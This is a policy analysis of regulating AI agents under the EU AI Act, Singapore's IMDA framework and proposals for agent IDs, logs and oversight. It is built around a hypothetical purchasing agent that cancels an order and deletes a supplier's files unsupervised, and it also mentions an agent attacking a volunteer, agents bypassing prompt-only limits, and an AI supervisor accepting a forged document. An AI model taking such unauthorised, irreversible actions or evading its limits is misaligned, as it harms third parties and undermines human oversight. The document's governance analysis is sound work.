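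Article 112 requires the European Commission to review the uses in Annex III every year, according to the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Under the 2024 text, the Commission must also report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the annex needs new areas. Such a report can lead to a legislative proposal, which Parliament and the Council would have to adopt. Purchasing could be added this way, but it would be an odd fit for a list meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

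Lawmakers could have addressed agents when they negotiated the Digital Omnibus. *EU AI law changes should cover AI agents, ban sexual deepfakes* (Bertuzzi, January 2026) reported that a key member of the European Parliament wanted the revised Act to cover agents explicitly and to ban sexual deepfakes. The final regulation includes such a ban but no duties specific to agents.

Another member, Sergey Lagodinsky, asked the Commission about agents. According to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, Henna Virkkunen's reply left some people wondering whether agents always qualify as AI systems under the Act.

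### Classing agents by autonomy, permissions and reversibility

Several proposals would make an agent's legal duties depend on what it can do unsupervised. *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (Faroldi, 2026), a policy brief from the University of Pavia, explains why classification by use might fail. Assessing a product's risks requires a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and some idea of how likely and serious each harm is. A coffee machine meets these requirements because people can misuse it in only a few ways.

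Faroldi argues that a general agent meets none of them. People use it for whatever they need, so its purpose could be as broad as "helping users", which is too vague for an assessor to use. It can combine ordinary actions into sequences that its developer never anticipated. It can also change the likelihood of harm while it runs, for instance by altering a file that other people rely on.

This criticism fits a general office assistant better than it fits the purchasing agent, which had a clear and stable purpose. Anyone assessing that agent could have predicted that it might cancel the wrong order. But the Act attaches no oversight duty to buying supplies, however predictable the mistakes are.

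In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead propose classifying agents by autonomy, which they define as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They set out five levels based on the user's role. The table applies these levels to the purchasing agent.

| Level | User's role | How the purchasing agent would work |
|---|---|---|
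| 1 | Operator | The buyer runs the ordering and asks the agent for help with particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | The buyer and the agent share the work, and the buyer can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the ordering but asks for the buyer's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck or needs permission for a consequential action |
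| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the buyer can only read the logs or switch it off |

On the night of the cancelled order, the agent was in effect running at level 5. Feng and colleagues stress that developers choose the level, and that even a very capable agent can run at a low level. The software firm could have sold the agent at level 4 with the same model and tools.

Businesses already use the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites the levels of driving automation as a precedent for regulating by level. Cars are easier to regulate this way, though, because they all have roughly the same task and can cause the same kinds of harm.

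An agent's autonomy is a poor measure of the harm it could do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that performs calculations in the background all day without supervision. It is highly autonomous, but its only tool is a calculator. They use the separate term *agency* for what an agent's tools enable it to do. A legal rule based only on autonomy would cover this harmless agent and could miss a level 4 agent with access to a company's bank account.

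Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a proposal with this weakness, the "Risk Jump" mechanism that the legal researchers Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo suggested in 2025. It would automatically classify any highly autonomous system as high-risk, whatever its area of use. Nugteren thinks the principle deserves serious consideration but wants regulators to consider both how far an agent can start actions on its own initiative and how sensitive its tools are. Regulators would then treat an agent that can only query a search engine differently from one that can move money.

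Nugteren suggests that the Commission consider this approach when it uses its powers under Article 7. But that article lets the Commission add high-risk uses only within the areas already listed in Annex III, so a rule that applies regardless of area would need legislation.

The Commission's advisers have come close to endorsing these criteria. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the Commission's chief scientific advisors and its independent ethics group, calls for stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for both high-risk uses and "highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments". Under this approach, lower-risk applications could progress faster. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the Commission's news page describes a joint statement by the two groups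 as an unusual step.

Because that recommendation uses "or", an agent that permanently deletes files would need stronger safeguards even if it had no high-risk use. The abstract does not specify which law should require these safeguards or whether the provider or the deployer would be responsible for them. The advisers also want the EU to enforce the existing Act and avoid weakening it, so they are stating a principle more than proposing an amendment to Article 6.

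#### Technology-neutral law and the definition of an agent

One objection to all these proposals is that the Act is meant to be technology-neutral, and a special class for agents could soon be out of date.

It would also be difficult to define which agents the duties cover. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of competing criteria and scales, shows little agreement even on terms. In one scale, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 because it works only when a person calls on it, while in another, the user is the consultant at level 3 because the agent has taken the initiative. A law that referred to "consultant-level" agents could therefore mean either level.

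These objections are strong against a rule for anything that counts as an "agent", but weaker against a rule based on what a system is permitted to do. Lawmakers could avoid the word "agent" and cover any AI system that can delete other people's data or cancel contracts without a person's approval. Such a rule would still treat similar programs differently. An old stock-control program with fixed rules can also cancel orders, but it usually falls outside the Act because it does not infer how to generate its outputs.

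#### Certificates and the risk of nominal approval

To establish an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which a government agency, nonprofit or company would issue after testing. A certificate would state the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew it if the tools or environment changed, although minor updates could get a faster check.

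This would have helped the supplier. If the software firm had certified the purchasing agent for only email and the order book, connecting it to the supplier's shared folder would have required a new certificate, and an assessor might have asked why the agent needed permission to delete files. But businesses often connect new tools to their software, so a small firm could be constantly applying for renewals.

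Feng and colleagues also sketch a test for an agent's level. Testers first run the agent without a user. If it does not reach a set success rate, they add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it does. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This works for an agent that succeeds once it has enough help, but it does not clearly assign a level to one that often makes mistakes and never asks for help, which is the kind a regulator would most want to find.

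Another problem is that providers could add an approval step just to obtain a lower autonomy level. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that try to earn money. The level 5 agent succeeds alone, while the level 4 agent needs only a user's click to approve. The level 4 agent is rated less autonomous, but the risks are similar. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4.

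If the Risk Jump had been law, the purchasing agent would have been high-risk, and both companies would have had oversight duties. That would have filled the missing role, but it might not have saved the order, because Article 14 is not meant to prevent commercial losses.

The software firm might instead have sold the agent at level 4 to avoid the duties of a high-risk provider. If that version had required a buyer's approval for every cancellation and deletion, both actions would have waited until morning. The rule would then have protected the supplier mainly by giving the firm a reason to sell an agent that the rule didn't cover.

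### Confining agents to narrow settings

Faroldi says regulators can restrict agents to "contexts narrow enough for product-style risk assessment" or develop new ways of governing agents that are too general for such assessment. The two approaches are meant to apply to different agents, so a regulator could adopt both.

Faroldi's examples of narrow settings are a coding agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment from which it cannot affect other systems) and a medical assistant that follows a fixed protocol. In such settings, an assessor could measure risk by comparing the agent's performance with that of an ideal agent in the same setting. Alternatively, the assessor could list the constraints that the agent must not violate, estimate how likely it is to violate each, and add up the results.

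Suppose tests show that the purchasing agent has a 0.2 percent chance each night of making a wrongful cancellation, a 0.1 percent chance of deleting someone else's file, and a 0.05 percent chance of placing an order above its spending limit. The expected number of violations is 0.0035 a night, or about 1.3 a year. Regulators could set a maximum for this figure, which is more than the Act now offers for an ordinary agent. But unless the assessor weighted violations by severity, a deleted file would count the same as an order slightly over the limit. The estimates would also hold only while the agent's setting stayed the same.

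The purchasing agent already had a single purpose, so limiting its purpose would not have changed anything that night. Its setting was much wider, since it could write to anyone and change another company's files. Confining it would have meant giving it read-only access to the folder, a fixed list of products, a spending limit and no ability to cancel orders. These restrictions would have prevented both accidents, but the wholesaler would have lost part of what it paid for, an agent that could cancel a late delivery overnight and order from someone else.

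Testing narrow agents separately can also miss risks that arise when they are combined. Nugteren cites an experiment that combined two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. The pair generated vulnerable software in 43 percent of cases, compared with under 3 percent for either model alone. The experiment studied how an adversary could misuse a combination of safe models, so it does not show how often ordinary agents would go wrong by accident.

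For general agents, Faroldi suggests *normative governance*. People have no intended purpose, and the law governs them by imposing obligations on them directly. Faroldi argues that sufficiently general agents could be governed similarly if developers built them to recognise legal norms as reasons for action, rather than as drawbacks to weigh against benefits. Faroldi calls this Law-Following AI, acknowledges that it is technically demanding, and asks the Commission to study the institutions it would need, including compulsory insurance.

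An agent of this kind might have refused to delete files it had identified as the supplier's. It might still have cancelled the order, because an agent that respects contracts can misread the contract or the delivery date. Faroldi's argument also relies on agents being responsive to reasons "by construction if properly designed", which assumes that developers can already do the hardest part, designing such agents. Designing agents to follow the law would still leave open who has to notice when they don't.

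In the nearer term, Faroldi recommends that the Act's technical standards include a separate risk-assessment track for agents, based on how likely they are to violate constraints. Faroldi also recommends that the Code of Practice require tests of whole sequences of actions, since a series of harmless steps can have a harmful result. Both recommendations would improve the testing of agents and models that the Act already regulates strictly, but neither would by itself require the wholesaler to do anything.

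### Basic duties for every organisation that runs an agent

A more direct approach is to place a few duties on any organisation that runs an agent, whatever the agent is used for. The organisation would name a responsible person, limit the agent's permissions and require approval for irreversible steps. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes these precautions in the most detail.

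Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework covers organisations that build their own agents and those that buy them, so in Singapore it would apply to both the software firm and the wholesaler.

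#### Assessing the risk and limiting permissions

IMDA asks organisations to judge an agent's risk before using it. Some criteria concern how much damage the agent could do: its field of work, its access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Others concern how likely it is to make a mistake, such as its autonomy and the complexity of its task. Unlike the Act's classification, this assessment would change if the wholesaler gave its agent access to another folder.

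In one of IMDA's examples, an agent invents an inventory figure, and later steps use it to order far too much or too little stock. A person who checked only the final order might miss the error because the order would match the false figure.

IMDA next recommends giving the agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforcing this through access controls rather than instructions. In a separate case study on OpenClaw, the agent software behind the attack on the volunteer, IMDA warns that a model may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in its prompt. It also advises against leaving such an agent unsupervised for long periods, which is the closest the guidance comes to a duty to watch an agent while it runs.

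#### Naming a responsible person

IMDA wants organisations to allocate responsibility clearly among their leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. At the accounting firm PwC Singapore, for example, the "use case owner" of an agent system that drafts reports remains accountable for the system's responsible use and must ensure appropriate human oversight.

The guidance is less strict about who must answer for each agent. An organisation should link the agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". A department is a weak substitute for a named person, because everyone in it can assume that a colleague is checking. Another agent is weaker still. In the vending-machine trial, both the shopkeeper agent and its AI supervisor accepted a forged document. If lawmakers turned the guidance into a legal duty, they would need to require that each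 agent be linked to a person with the authority to stop it.

#### Approving irreversible steps

IMDA considers it impractical at scale for humans to continuously oversee everything agents do. It recommends requiring human approval for unusual behaviour and for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Users can add their own requirements, such as having to approve any purchase above a certain amount.

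The software company Dayos shows how this can work. It scored each type of request to its IT help desk by how serious a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the solution. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

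The wholesaler could sort its purchasing agent's actions in the same way:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices | Low | Yes | The agent, with occasional audits |
| Placing a small routine order | Low | Usually | The agent, with occasional audits |
| Cancelling an order or placing a large one | High | Only if the supplier agrees | The agent proposes, and a buyer approves |
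| Deleting a supplier's files | High | Perhaps not | A person only |

Under this arrangement, the agent would have had no permission to delete the files. It could have sent a request to cancel the order, but nobody was there to answer. IMDA recommends that software deny an action by default when no human supervisor can be reached, so the order would have stood, and a buyer could have rejected the request in the morning.

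Denial by default can cause losses too. If the agent had correctly spotted a duplicate order that could be cancelled only before midnight, the same rule would have left the wholesaler paying for both orders. The wholesaler could reduce this risk by having someone on call to review requests involving large amounts. For most businesses, preventing irreversible mistakes is probably worth an occasional missed deadline.

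#### Making the precautions compulsory

Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, applies whatever a system's risk class and is a model for this kind of duty. A similar article could cover every deployer whose system can take irreversible actions affecting other people. It could require them to name a person in charge, remove unnecessary permissions and hold those actions for approval. This would not require adding a new high-risk area to Annex III. Like the Act's other duties on deployers, the duty would not cover private users.

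Lawmakers would have to define the scope of such a duty more precisely than IMDA does. IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is and only describes some common features, which is enough for voluntary guidance but not for a law that carries fines. Lawmakers would also have to define "irreversible". IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending emails. Applied literally, that would require a buyer to approve every routine question a purchasing agent emails about a delivery. A better test would be whether the message changes someone's rights or obligations, as a cancellation does but a price enquiry does not.

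Cost is the strongest objection for small firms. IMDA's division of responsibilities assumes several teams, but a wholesaler with fifteen employees might have one person to do all the work. Some of the case studies also describe measures that few small companies could afford. For example, Stability Solutions, which runs 26 agents around the clock, has employees vet outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them.

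The most useful precautions take much less work. Removing permission to delete files takes a few minutes, and approving 40 actions a day would take the buyer about 20 minutes. A law requiring only these steps would not burden the wholesaler much, as long as the software allowed them. IMDA advises organisations to ask vendors for such controls and, if they are missing, to look elsewhere or give the agent less to do. A small customer has little power to make a vendor add an approval step, so a duty on deployers would work properly only if agent providers also had a duty to supply one.

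There is also little evidence of how much the precautions reduce mistakes. IMDA's case studies come largely from companies describing their own systems. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but doesn't report how often its agent makes mistakes or how many its reviewers catch.

A legal duty to have people approve agents' actions could easily become a formality, given how few dangerous commands people refused in the experiments on approval. To address this problem, IMDA recommends short, clear requests that explain the risk, training in how agents typically fail, and reviewers who know the subject. It also recommends auditing the reviewers regularly, and suggests that a low rejection rate or very fast responses may be signs of rubber-stamping.

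The rejection rate is a poor test when an agent is fairly reliable. If the buyer reviews 40 actions a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer would find only one error every 25 working days on average. A buyer who approved everything without reading it would have almost the same record, and an auditor would need many months of data to tell the two apart.

Response times are more informative, since nobody can check a contract in two seconds, but a buyer could learn to wait before clicking. The wholesaler could test its reviewer more directly by occasionally inserting a false request, such as a proposal to cancel an order the warehouse obviously needs, and setting the software to block it whatever the answer. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. If a law required approval without such a test, the wholesaler could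 collect a complete set of signed approvals without protecting its suppliers any better.

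## Proposals for identifying agents, recording their actions and sharing responsibility

Approval steps help a company control its own agent but do little for outsiders. If an agent deletes a supplier's files, the supplier may not know which agent did it, who runs it or whom to call. Researchers have proposed giving agents identifiers, keeping records of what they do, and dividing duties more clearly among the companies involved. Most of these proposals would make it easier to find the responsible company, but few would require anyone to watch an agent while it runs.

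### How an agent identifier would work

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID made up of an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and a set of attributes, such as a safety report, a list of past incidents or the name of the company running the system. Each ID belongs to one *instance*, which is roughly one agent working for one user with its own history. A software firm may run the same purchasing agent for 300 wholesalers. If one of those instances deleted files, an ID for the product alone would not show which one.

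The company that runs the agent for its customers would issue the ID. Chan and colleagues call this company the "deployer", but under the Act the deployer is the customer that uses the agent. If the software firm hosts the purchasing agent, the firm would issue the ID and the wholesaler would be the Act's deployer. When an agent starts other agents to do part of its work, their IDs would link back to it, so an investigator could trace their actions to the agent that started them.

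A website or supplier that receives an ID has to check that it is genuine. An attacker could alter the ID in transit, forge one in a reputable company's name, or attach a real ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration, and a digital signature exposes forgery. To stop someone reusing a real ID with a different agent, the issuer has to tie the ID cryptographically to the original agent's outputs, as an existing standard does for information about where images and other content came from.

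A genuine ID does not necessarily reveal who is behind an agent. That requires what *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls *identity binding*, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent. The paper compares this to the way number plates and registries connect cars to drivers. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and disclose it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

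For the purchasing agent, the whole process might work like this:

1. The software firm sets up an agent for the wholesaler, issues an ID and records the wholesaler as the customer.
2. The agent sends the signed ID with every request to the supplier's shared folder.
3. The service that hosts the folder checks the signature and reads the attributes, which might show that the agent works without approval at night.
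4. The service either refuses the request to delete files or carries it out and stores the ID with the record of the deletion.
5. The supplier finds the files missing and reports the ID to the software firm, which can stop the agent and identify the wholesaler.

The supplier could probably have guessed who was responsible without an ID, because it had given the wholesaler access to the folder. From an ID, the supplier would mainly have learned that software had deleted the files and which company could stop that software. An ID would have been much more useful to the open-source volunteer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked in a blog post, because he had no relationship with whoever was running the agent.

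An ID could also carry certificates from outside auditors, such as the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues includes a warning from the early web, when a company now called TrustArc certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. When certificates are easy to get, untrustworthy companies have the strongest reason to seek them.

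IDs are useful only if other companies' systems recognise them. Services could encourage the use of IDs by limiting how many requests an agent without one may send. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified where agents make large financial transactions or contact people, and the purchasing agent does both. Even so, their 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments and would still let agents without IDs use services.

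### Identity projects in Europe and the United States

The Brussels think tank CEPS wants the EU itself to build a digital identity system for AI agents. Its April commentary, *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), points out that European law on trusted digital identities, mainly eIDAS, assumes that only people and legally constituted organisations act online. CEPS calls for cryptographically secured identities for agents, secure protocols for their dealings with people, and ways to certify the real-world context of their actions.

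The commentary makes a good case that an authority cannot assign responsibility for an action it cannot trace. But it does not specify who would issue the identities, which agents would need one or who could look up the company behind an agent. Those choices would determine whether the system helped the supplier. If only the police could search the register, for example, the supplier could not use it to find the company and try to get its files back.

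In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking a narrower approach. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. One of these standards is OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. The project would cover telling agents apart from human users, controlling agents' access, linking agents to the people who delegated tasks to them, and recording what agents do.

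The wholesaler could use such standards to give the purchasing agent its own account. If the agent worked through a buyer's account, the records might show only that the buyer had cancelled the order. With a separate account, they would show that the agent had cancelled it and which buyer, if any, had authorised the cancellation. The wholesaler could also withdraw the agent's access without locking the buyer out.

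The supplier would gain less, because NIST's project will begin with agents inside organisations and leave external agents from untrusted sources until later. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes *local* identifiers, which identify an agent within one organisation's systems, from *global* ones, which let anyone on the internet refer to it. The wholesaler can manage its agent with a local identifier, but the supplier needs a global one that the software firm can match to the local one.

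NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the paper, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference session. The demonstration project was still only planned at that point. NIST has meanwhile begun a series of blog posts on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST's standards do not bind companies in the EU, but software firms that sell in both the EU and the US may prefer to build one system.

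### What logs must record and who keeps them

An identifier can show whose agent deleted the files but not why. Suppose the purchasing agent misread a supplier's email at nine in the evening, stored the wrong delivery date in its memory, and cancelled the order at two in the morning because the goods seemed late. A log of completed actions would show only the cancellation. To find the cause, an investigator would need a fuller record:

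- the agent's instructions and permissions that night, and the version of the model
- the emails and data it read, and where they came from
- each tool request, its result and the time
- what the agent stored in its memory and later used
- any approval, and who gave it
- the identifiers of other agents involved

No single company automatically has all of this. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that the company running an agent can generally see all of the agent's outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only those that concern its own service. In the example, the software firm could record the whole sequence if it hosted the agent. The folder service would know about the deletion but not the misread email. The wholesaler might have only a list of orders, unless its contract gave it access to the firm's log.

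The wholesaler might sue the software firm, so the firm has an interest in what the log shows. Booth and colleagues therefore ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to trace each action back to a human authorisation. As a simple precaution, the wholesaler could receive its own copy of the log as the agent works, so neither company could later change the record without the other noticing.

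Even a complete log may not settle what went wrong. Nugteren cites a 2025 study of failures in multi-agent systems. The best automated method identified the agent responsible in 53.5 percent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 percent. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the cases. Newer models may do better, but a small supplier still could not expect to find the cause of a failure quickly from its logs.

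Full logs also reduce privacy, because they contain the names, messages and habits of people who never chose to deal with an agent. A sales clerk's apology for a late delivery, with a remark about a sick child, could remain in the software firm's records for years. Nugteren proposes that how detailed the logs are and how long companies keep them should depend on the risk. For example, the software firm could keep the list of tool requests for six months but delete the text of routine emails after a few weeks. Each company could also keep its own records and share the relevant ones only after an incident, using the agent's identifier to match them. This would expose less personal data than a central archive but slow investigations.

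#### Monitoring while the agent runs

Monitoring can prevent damage that logs would only help to address afterwards. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues describes an *oversight layer*, which detects when an agent needs outside intervention and lets a person or another program intervene. A simple version would be an approval step for large cancellations. The layer could also record the buyer's decision, which would help a court decide who was at fault.

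Unlike an identifier, an oversight layer or a mechanism for undoing an agent's actions works even if no other company adopts one. Both would also have done more than an identifier to save the order and the files, so a wholesaler with a limited budget should pay for them first.

American security agencies have published similar advice for more dangerous settings. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. They may also suit organisations that deploy such agents, according to the agencies. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, shutting down undesired activity and coordinating with affected parties. If the wholesaler followed them, it would contact the supplier about the deleted files instead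 of waiting for a complaint.

### Dividing duties among the three companies

The Future Society's report *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet, was an early attempt to work out what each company should do about agents under the Act. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a short talk about the report, Staes-Polet explains that the duties should reflect each company's expertise, resources and access to information. In identifying risks, for example, the model provider maps the general ways harm could arise. The work becomes more specific further down the chain, until the deployer does little more than fill in a form.

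In the purchasing agent's case, the model company would identify the danger that an agent with file access might delete the wrong files. The software firm would describe how this could happen in a folder that two businesses share. The wholesaler would list the folders its agent can reach. Staes-Polet puts particular responsibility on model providers because they have the most money and technical skill.

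This is a reasonable way to divide the testing, but it gives the wholesaler too little responsibility. Only the wholesaler knows which orders it needs and whether anyone is on duty at night, and a form completed before the agent starts work cannot replace that knowledge while the agent is running. The report's division also relies on the Act's existing chapters, so the wholesaler has no binding oversight duty unless the agent is high-risk.

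#### Information for regulators and guidance for companies

Gardhouse and colleagues focus more on what regulators can see. They recommend that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already supply under the Act, since no single company can observe how agents affect each other. They also want authorities to monitor agents' behaviour continuously, because a report written before an agent goes on sale soon becomes outdated.

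Pooling would help the AI Office notice if agents built on one model began cancelling orders across Europe. It would reveal little about a single purchasing agent, because the Act requires hardly any reports about such agents. Continuous visibility would require new reports or access to logs, and regulators who already lack staff would have to read them.

Gardhouse and Oueslati propose two more immediate steps. First, besides explaining human oversight, technical standards for high-risk systems should cover how to manage personal data that an agent collects continuously and how to measure accuracy when a task has no single right answer. Second, the AI Office should tell model providers which uses in agents they must foresee, what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, and who must deal with risks that arise between agents. Neither step needs new legislation, so neither can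 give the wholesaler a duty that the Act does not contain.

#### Agents from different providers

Duties are hardest to divide when different companies' agents interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no program had malfunctioned. Nugteren argues that, under the Act, each provider is expected to analyse its own system's interactions, but there is no mechanism for combining the findings.

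Nugteren proposes assigning responsibility according to what each party can see. Model providers would document how their models are known to behave with other agents and state where they have not tested this. The companies that build and use agents would be mainly responsible for testing them where they are actually used. If the purchasing agent negotiated with a supplier's sales agent, the software firm would first test the purchasing agent against agents that bargain aggressively or give conflicting information. The wholesaler would then try it on a few small orders with that supplier.

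After a failure, the AI Office would coordinate a joint investigation, because each provider's log would contain only one side of the conversation. Outsiders could also submit evidence of suspected incidents between agents, so the supplier could report a pattern of strange cancellations even if it did not know which provider was at fault. Nugteren wants to test these arrangements in voluntary pilots before they become fixed rules.

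Another recommendation is for the AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to publish templates that deployers could use when buying agents, with requirements for identification, logging and safe coordination. This would directly help small customers, such as a wholesaler with fifteen employees, who are unlikely to write such terms themselves. Nugteren's proposals mostly concern high-risk systems, but the wholesaler could also use the template to buy an agent outside the high-risk categories.

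### Finding the responsible company and requiring supervision

An agent can have an identifier and a complete log of its actions and still run without human supervision. The table separates measures that provide information from those that could make someone supervise the agent, and shows how far each could be applied without a new law.

| Measure | What it would achieve | Possible without new legislation | Would need legislation |
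|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Shows which agent acted | Technical standards, or a service's terms of use | A general duty to carry one |
| Link to a person or company | Shows who runs the agent | Contracts with the issuer or an intermediary | A compulsory register |
| Detailed action log | Shows what happened | Contracts and technical standards | A general duty to log and share records |
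| Joint investigations | Combine several companies' records | AI Office guidance and voluntary pilots | Compulsory cooperation for ordinary agents |
| Purchasing template | Lets a customer demand controls | AI Office guidance | Compulsory contract terms |
| Named supervisor | Makes someone watch the agent | A contract or voluntary promise | A general duty on deployers |

A compulsory identifier for agents would need legislation. Article 50, the Act's existing transparency rule, requires people to know that they are dealing with AI, but not whose AI it is. According to Nugteren, the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 50, published in May 2026, confirm that the rule covers agents and that an "interaction" can consist of actions as well as messages. If a provider cannot tell whether its agent will interact with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever such an interaction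 is likely. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that identifiers could become part of this kind of disclosure, but guidelines can only interpret the existing duty and cannot add a new one.

Contracts are the quickest way to ensure that agents are identified and supervised. A supplier with enough bargaining power could give only agents with an ID access to its folder and require a named employee to approve every deletion. The service that hosts the folder has more influence because it could set the same conditions for all its users.

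Information can still improve supervision indirectly. A wholesaler that knows others can trace its agent's mistakes has more reason to prevent them, and a log makes it easier for the supplier to sue. This pressure is weak when losses are small or the supplier depends on the wholesaler's business. If lawmakers want someone to monitor the agent before it causes damage, they have to impose that duty separately, for example through the minimum duties on deployers.

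### Unregistered agents, surveillance and dependence on large companies

The people most likely to misuse agents are the least likely to register them. When someone runs an agent on downloaded model weights, there may be no company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service, like the one Let's Encrypt uses to give websites free security certificates, so that people who run their own agents could request IDs. An ID issued that easily would prove little about its owner. Users could also lend their IDs, or have a registered agent buy something for an unregistered one.

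This objection is strong when identifiers are meant to stop criminals, but weaker for ordinary business agents, because the wholesaler isn't trying to hide and wants suppliers to trust its emails. Chan and colleagues suggest in the paper on visibility that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could help oversee large operations that have no other host. Cloud companies couldn't help oversee an agent running on somebody's home computer.

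Surveillance is a more serious problem for private people. A fixed ID would let companies follow an agent across websites, as cookies do with browsers. A personal assistant's history could reveal its owner's health, politics and finances. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could force issuers to name users, that attackers could use IDs to pick out valuable targets, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

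Businesses have a weaker claim to anonymity, since they already put their names on orders and invoices. A sensible rule would therefore require companies to identify themselves when their agents make contracts or change other people's data, and exempt private users unless their agents do something with similar consequences. Even then, a supplier would need to know only that a verified person was responsible for the agent, and could get the name through a court if something went wrong.

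Identifiers could also strengthen the largest AI companies. If banks and online shops accepted only IDs from a few well-known issuers, the software firm might have to host its agent with one of them, and people who ran their own models could lose access to basic services. The issuer would learn which businesses use agents and could cut them off. Open technical standards and a choice of issuers would reduce this dependence. A public system like the one CEPS wants could reduce it further, as long as a small firm could get an identity without buying its agent or model from a particular company.
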